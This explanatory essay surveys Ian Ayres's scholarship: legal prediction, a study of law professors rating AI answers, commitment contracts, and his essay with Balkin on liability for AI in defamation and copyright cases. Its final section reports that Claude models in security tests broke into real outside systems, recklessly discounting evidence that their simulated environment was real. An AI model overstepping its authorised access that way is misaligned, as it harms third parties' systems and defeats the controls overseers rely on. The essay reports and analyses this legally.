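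The standard protection in machine learning is an out-of-sample test, in which the analyst builds a model from some of the data and checks it on the rest. Ayres and Listokin illustrate the problem with a decision tree for fair use, the copyright defense that permits some copying without a license. The defense also matters to the copyright safe harbor that Ayres has proposed for AI companies. Under the statute, courts must consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied and the effect on the market. Like the tree for O'Connor's votes, a fair use tree turns such considerations into a series of questions.

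In a hypothetical example, an analyst has 100 fair-use decisions, builds decision trees from 80 of them and keeps 20 for testing. A tree with three questions gets 64 of the 80 right, and a tree with 25 questions gets all 80. On the 20 new cases, the small tree gets 15 right and the large one only 12. The large tree's extra questions reflected peculiarities of the first 80 cases, so the analyst should use the small tree. A judge could similarly work out a rule from some of the precedents and check whether it gives the right result in the others.

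That is difficult in practice because a judge has usually read the leading cases already, so few are new, and many legal questions have too few precedents to divide up. Fair use poses a further problem, because judges may "stampede" the four factors, meaning that they bring each one into line with the result they have reached. Beebe, who has studied fair-use opinions statistically, examines how far they do this. If they often do, a tree built on their findings will look accurate without revealing what decided the case. Martin and colleagues avoided this problem by using only facts available before oral argument.

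The method is also easier to defend when lawyers use it than when judges do. A lawyer advising a client wants to know what a court will do and can ignore an odd precedent if that improves the forecast, but a trial judge has to follow a binding precedent even if it looks like noise. A decision that doesn't fit the others may be a mistake or the first recognition of a sound exception. A judge has to read the court's reasons to tell which, and a tree built from facts and outcomes leaves those reasons out.

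### Law professors judge AI answers

Ayres also co-authored *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI beat law professors at answering questions about contracts. Sixteen American professors wrote forty questions of the kind that contracts students ask after class. The professors wrote short answers, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between a human answer and an AI answer, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student.

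The professors chose the AI answer 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful, meaning likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12.06% of answers written by professors. Results varied widely between professors. Boston reports in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* that the best professor won 51% of comparisons with the AI systems and the weakest won 3%. The share of answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% for one professor to almost 40% for another. But every professor preferred the AI answers overall when judging.

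One possible explanation is that AI systems write more smoothly. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, and measured features such as clarity and confidence of tone. These features explained only part of the preference. The AI systems also did about as well on hypothetical cases and policy questions as on recall. In a blind comparison in another setting, *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters also put an AI tutor ahead of human tutors on four measures, although its lead on engagement could have been chance.

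The study is good evidence that professors prefer these systems' short written answers to those of most of their peers. It is weaker evidence of how good professors' answers could be, because the professors wrote briefly, generally without research, on questions other people had posed. The setup resembles a quick exchange after class, but without the follow-up question that helps a teacher find out what a student has misunderstood.

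The researchers also did not measure whether students learn more. A clear answer may help a student, or it may keep them from working out something they needed to work out themselves. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how best to use these tools for learning is "still an open question". A randomized trial of the kind Ayres praised in *Super Crunchers* could help answer it by giving some students an AI tutor and then comparing all the students' results on an exam taken without one.

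The researchers also used another AI model as a judge to rank more systems across 42,652 comparisons. All the AI systems beat the professors on average, but the exact ranking is less reliable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, warns that AI judges tend to favor long answers. The survey also cites a test in which 17 law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide and agreed only moderately.

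### Penalizing your future self

*Carrots and Sticks* (2010) is about incentives, including those people set for themselves. A person who wants to exercise can still gain by agreeing to a penalty for not doing so. The usual explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever is happening now.

Suppose someone counts everything in the future at half its value. A gym session takes 6 units of effort and later brings 10 units of health. On Sunday, Wednesday's session is still in the future, so the effort counts as 3 and the health as 5, and the person plans to go. On Wednesday the effort counts as the full 6 while the health still counts as 5, so the person stays home. Now suppose that on Sunday they agree to pay a penalty of 3 units, due later, if they skip the session. On Wednesday the penalty counts as 1.5, which is more than the 1 unit they would save by staying home, so they go as planned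 and owe no penalty.

A commitment contract works only if people foresee the problem and choose a large enough penalty. Someone who expects to go anyway sees no need for a contract. If the penalty is only 1 unit, it counts as 0.5 on Wednesday, so the person still stays home and also pays the penalty. A penalty that is too small does the same kind of harm as guilt that failed to stop people in the littering example, which only made them feel worse.

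Ayres co-founded stickK in 2007 to sell this idea as a service, with partners including the economist Dean Karlan. A user sets a goal and a deadline and can stake money, which the site collects only if the user fails. The user can also name a referee, such as a friend or colleague, to confirm the user's reports. This makes lying harder, though a kind friend may overlook a failure. The user chooses who gets any forfeited money. Losing $100 to a favorite charity is a weak threat, so the site also offers "anti-charities", organizations that the user opposes.

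### Do commitment contracts work?

The best-known evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Philippines. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account. Smokers who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK and that Jonathan Zinman was on its research advisory board.

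Eleven percent of the smokers accepted the offer. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The effect was still there in surprise tests at twelve months, after the contracts had ended, so smokers had not stopped just to pass the first test.

If the offer made no difference to the people who turned it down, the whole effect came from the 11% who signed up. Their chance of passing would then have risen by roughly 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11), a large increase for smokers. But 66% of those who signed up still failed to quit, according to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of antipoverty programs. J-PAL also notes that deposit collectors regularly visited some participants. The visits may account for part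 of the effect.

The trial also shows why stickK's own success rates are poor evidence. About 34% of the smokers who signed up quit, but the rough calculation above suggests that about 7 of those 34 percentage points were people who would have quit anyway. A website can't estimate that share from its users' records alone, because they include no control group. Users who stake money may succeed more often than others because they were more determined to begin with, and some may report successes that nobody checked.

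*Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), by Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, reports an experiment on these contracts with 1,248 gym members. The members chose between a sum of money with no conditions and the same sum payable only if they went to the gym often enough. Many took the conditional offer, and it raised attendance. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, which makes little sense as a remedy for weak willpower. Choosing a contract had little to do with how much trouble people had keeping to their plans, and information that made members more aware of this trouble reduced demand for the contracts. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left members worse off on average, and that a simple payment for each visit would have achieved the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

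## The argument with Jack Balkin about liability for AI

Ayres thinks AI programs form no intentions, or at least none like a person's. This matters because many legal rules require mens rea, a state of mind such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, before anyone is liable. For example, an American newspaper that prints a false accusation against a senator is liable only if it knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, a test lawyers call actual malice. When a chatbot invents the accusation, there may be nobody who had either state of mind.

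Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that such rules might leave no one liable for harm done through AI. Balkin is a constitutional scholar at Yale. The University of Chicago Law Review published the essay online in November 2024, four months after the two posted a short version on an Oxford law blog.

### Ascribed intention and objective standards

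Ayres and Balkin offer two ways to deal with an AI program's lack of a state of mind. The first is to ascribe intention to the program without proof, by having courts presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is an objective standard, which measures conduct against what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor thought. Contract law already uses such a standard. If a seller signs an order while secretly planning not to deliver, a court goes by what the buyer could reasonably conclude from the signature.

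People and companies are liable for harm caused by an AI program. The program is like an agent, and the person or company it acts for is like a principal, whose duty depends on the rule that applies to human beings.

| What makes a person liable | What would make a company liable for its program |
|---|---|
| Purpose, knowledge or recklessness | Lack of reasonable care in designing, maintaining or using the program |
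| Negligence | Negligence |
| Less than the highest care, for a fiduciary such as a trustee | The same |
| Causing the harm, even without fault (strict liability) | The same |

Only the first row is a change in the law. Under it, a company would be liable for carelessness where an equally careless person would not be.

Ayres and Balkin describe several ways to be liable for an AI program. A principal is responsible for what a program does on its behalf, so a retailer whose purchasing program orders 10,000 chairs can't escape the contract by showing that no employee saw the order. A company is also liable if it trains or supervises a program carelessly, like an employer who puts an untrained driver in a truck. For faulty designs, Ayres and Balkin borrow the risk-utility test from product liability, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. A company that hosts a program for others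 must make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

They add that replacing a human agent with an AI program should not lower anyone's duty of care. A firm that replaces its trustees with a program would still owe clients a trustee's full duty. Both this rule and the focus on people draw on Balkin's earlier work. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski cites Balkin's "The Path of Robotics Law" when discussing the "substitution effect", the question of what the law should do when an AI system replaces a human actor. In a 2016 article, Balkin argued that digital companies owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they collect.

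Ascribed intention is the less developed half of the proposal. Ayres and Balkin take it from the law of intentional torts, but the rule they cite covers only actors who know that harm is certain or nearly certain. Foreseeable harm is a much larger category. A driver who texts can foresee a crash, yet courts treat the crash as negligent, not intended. Ayres and Balkin also do not ascribe an intention to the program in either of the two applications they work through, defamation and copyright. Ascription might matter more for promissory fraud, the subject of *Insincere Promises*, because that claim requires a misrepresented intention. If a sales program promised deliveries the company could not make, a customer might have no fraud claim unless a court ascribed an intention to someone or something.

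### Whose liberty the rules protect

Ayres and Balkin have to explain why a company should be liable for its program's mistake when a person would not be liable for the same one. They start from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the defendant understood they were putting others in fear. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people who are unsure what the law allows, or who fear a mistaken verdict or the cost of a trial, will censor even their lawful speech. This subjective standard lets some harmful speech go unpunished to protect lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin answer that today's AI programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

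The First Amendment also protects listeners, who may want to hear what a chatbot produces. Ayres and Balkin reply that the standard is generally the same whether a court considers the rights of speakers or listeners. Someone who knowingly lies about a senator is liable even if an audience wanted to hear the lie.

That reply shows that listeners get no more protection than speakers, but not that they should get less when the speaker is a program. Ayres and Balkin also insist that the real parties in interest are always human beings, and those people can be deterred. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a senator's real criminal record. If the company is liable for every careless error about politicians, it may set the chatbot to refuse all such questions, and the voter then loses true information. Some of Kagan's worry therefore applies to AI companies, although they can test for errors and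 insure against them more easily than a single person posting online.

Actual malice is a constitutional rule, so a state legislature could not adopt the proposal to replace it with negligence for chatbots unless courts accepted that the rule does not cover them.

### Defamation and defective products

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, predicts text in response to a prompt. Because it does not research a story as a journalist would, Ayres and Balkin compare it to a product that may have a design defect. The model's designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter out harmful statements, test the model and keep updating it. They would also have to warn users when the risk of a defamatory answer is high, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each would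 have a duty suited to its role.

People who use the model also have duties. Someone who publishes a chatbot's answer should first take reasonable steps to check it, at least until models make far fewer errors. Ayres and Balkin would count it as actual malice if a person wrote a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not.

An example with invented numbers shows what the design standard would require. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 false accusations a year, each doing $10,000 of harm. A filter that costs $300,000 would stop 60 of them and prevent $600,000 of harm, so reasonable care requires it. A second filter would cost $500,000 and prevent only another $200,000 of harm, so a company can omit it without being negligent. The remaining 40 accusations do $400,000 of harm, and under a negligence rule the victims bear it.

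This fits poorly with another of the essay's aims, making AI companies internalize the costs of the risks they impose. Strict liability would lead the company to install the same filter and also make it pay the $400,000, which would raise the chatbot's price and discourage uses worth less than the harm they do. Ayres and Balkin prefer negligence for defamation because it is flexible and less likely to discourage useful innovation.

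### What courts have done about false statements

The essay cites Mark Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was then pending. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the answer falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled against Walters in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* summarizes the court's reasons. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He was also a public figure who could not show actual malice, and he admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

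The court partly reasoned as Ayres and Balkin had proposed. It considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and refused to call OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a program that makes mistakes, since that would amount to strict liability. But it compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher instead of a manufacturer and kept the actual malice test. It also gave weight to warnings, which may count for less as people come to rely on chatbots at work. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) suggests that courts may then find it harder to assume that users distrust chatbots.

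In a comment, the Washington think tank AEI welcomes the incentive the ruling gives companies to reduce errors. Goldman sees a weakness in the ruling because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. The risk-utility test that Ayres and Balkin favor would help, because a court could find a design defective even if the whole industry used it.

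A Delaware case went better for the plaintiff. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including false accusations of sexual assault and a made-up criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the claim. Both sides agreed, for purposes of the motion, that Starbuck was a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice by showing that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The judge did not attribute intent to the program or lower the standard to negligence.

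He may be able to do this because he had complained. Google's legal department received his letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from August 14. If the letters identified the false statements and the responsible staff did nothing, a court can examine the staff's state of mind. The gap that worries Ayres and Balkin therefore mainly affects public figures whom a program defames before anyone has told the company, since private individuals generally need to prove only negligence.

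The ruling came before either side had gathered evidence, and at that stage Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. The judge even let Starbuck rely on his allegation that Google's AI had produced text saying Google engineered it to damage people like him. If a language model only predicts text, as Ayres and Balkin describe it, such output is poor evidence of how engineers designed it.

In June 2026, a court in Munich held that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results, are Google's own words, so Google is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Google is contesting the decision (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). Like Ayres and Balkin, the court put responsibility on the company, but it treated Google as the speaker, not as the maker of a defective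 product. Evidence of careful testing will probably help a company less if the false statement counts as its own.

### Copyright and the proposed safe harbor

Intention matters less in copyright. A person can infringe without meaning to, although willful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin focus on the fair use defense. Courts usually decide it by comparing one new work with one original, which is hard to do for a program that can produce any number of new works.

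Ayres and Balkin therefore propose a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it has taken specified steps. The company might have to block outputs that closely match its training material, reject prompts that contain unlicensed works, keep its filters up to date and remove content when a copyright owner asks. If its efforts were sufficient, its practices would count as fair use even if an occasional copy got through. Ayres and Balkin compare the proposal to a 2023 Senate bill that would have made companies strictly liable for securities violations by AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations.

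The proposal makes it easier to hold companies liable for defamation but harder to hold them liable for copyright infringement. A company that took reasonable steps would escape liability for copies that could otherwise infringe regardless of its intentions. This is an exception to Ayres and Balkin's own principle that AI programs should face strict liability where people do.

Three rulings show how the safe harbor compares with what courts have done. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had filtered what users typed and what Claude returned, and the authors who sued did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of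 the case, the judge considered the filters when assessing the purpose of the training. But the judge did not make filters a condition of fair use, and they could not excuse the piracy. Ayres and Balkin's list of steps for their safe harbor does not include obtaining the books lawfully.

Two days later, another judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), but only because the thirteen authors suing it had not produced the right evidence. The judge's main concern was that a model trained on romance novels, for example, could flood the market with new ones and leave people with less reason to write them. Ayres and Balkin share this concern, but a filter would not help because the competing novels need not copy anything. They suggest that governments may have to find ways other than copyright to support creative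 work.

The third case involved a legal search engine that was not generative AI. ROSS Intelligence had trained it on memos built around Westlaw headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. The engine returned only passages from the opinions, which are free of copyright, so an output filter would have had nothing to block. ROSS still lost in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and held that the copying was not fair use because ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and aimed to compete directly with it.

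So none of these courts made fair use depend on reasonable steps to reduce infringement. They mostly asked how a company got its material, what it used the material for and how that use affected the market. Generalizing from three cases risks overfitting, the subject of an essay by Ayres and Listokin, and more cases are coming. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ROSS decision as the first by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, concludes that the question was still unsettled in early November.

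The other option Ayres and Balkin consider is licensing. They doubted that it could cover the many small producers whose work ends up in training data, and Meta's experience supports that doubt. According to the *Kadrey* ruling, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses but found that individual authors usually held the rights and that no organization could license those rights collectively. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group for rights holders, now tells the court hearing the cases against OpenAI that robust licensing markets for AI training exist.

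### Objections to the essay

Desai and Riedl (2026) object that the essay treats software as human, though they grant that it places responsibility on people. The essay's language of agents and presumed intentions makes this reading understandable. But its defamation proposal treats a model as a product, and the principal always pays, so the objection applies mainly to the intentions the essay ascribes to software.

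Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that AI agents sometimes act without any identifiable human who is responsible for them. If someone anonymously sets up a program that commits fraud online, Ayres and Balkin's other routes would let victims sue the developer or the host, but both may have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would get no compensation.

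A developer may also argue that it could not have foreseen what an autonomous program would do. This is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on reasonable care and foreseeable consequences. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should not accept this excuse merely because the particular chain of events was new or obscure. A company that gives a program access to customers' bank accounts can foresee that the program might lose their money, even if nobody can predict how.

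*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves and having companies design them to obey the law. A program that refuses an illegal instruction prevents the harm, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards and is of little use if the defendant cannot pay. This approach can work alongside liability, since a court could treat a company's failure to build in such refusals as a lack of reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan has separately defended negligence as a standard for foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products.

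In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite the essay as denying, on metaphysical grounds, that AI has intentions. They prefer a functional account, in which a court weighs several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. Their evidence includes experiments in which AI agents kept to a goal and formed new strategies to reach it. Their approach, like that of Ayres and Balkin, does not require making AI a legal person.

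The two accounts can still give different answers. When a chatbot invents a crime in reply to a simple question, the error is foreseeable, so Ayres and Balkin's presumption would cover it. But nothing suggests the chatbot was pursuing a goal, so a functional test would probably find no intention. The functional account needs more evidence about the system but is less likely to label an ordinary malfunction intentional.

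### Programs that pursue goals

In 2024, Ayres and Balkin limited their premise to the AI agents "we currently have". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

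Mens rea rules require a state of mind such as recklessness, and in 2026 it is harder to say that such a word does not apply to an AI program. Under a functional test, the models may well have intended to break into a system. It is less clear whether they intended to break into a real one, since they had been told that it was simulated. An objective standard avoids that question by making liability depend on whether the people running the tests should have checked the connection.

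The conduct undermines the essay's wording more than its argument for objective standards, which depends on programs having no liberty for the law to protect. A program can pursue a goal persistently without having a claim to liberty. The premise would be seriously weakened if AI programs came to have interests of their own that the law ought to respect. For now, the incidents make it harder for a company that leaves a test system connected to the internet after September 2026 to claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.
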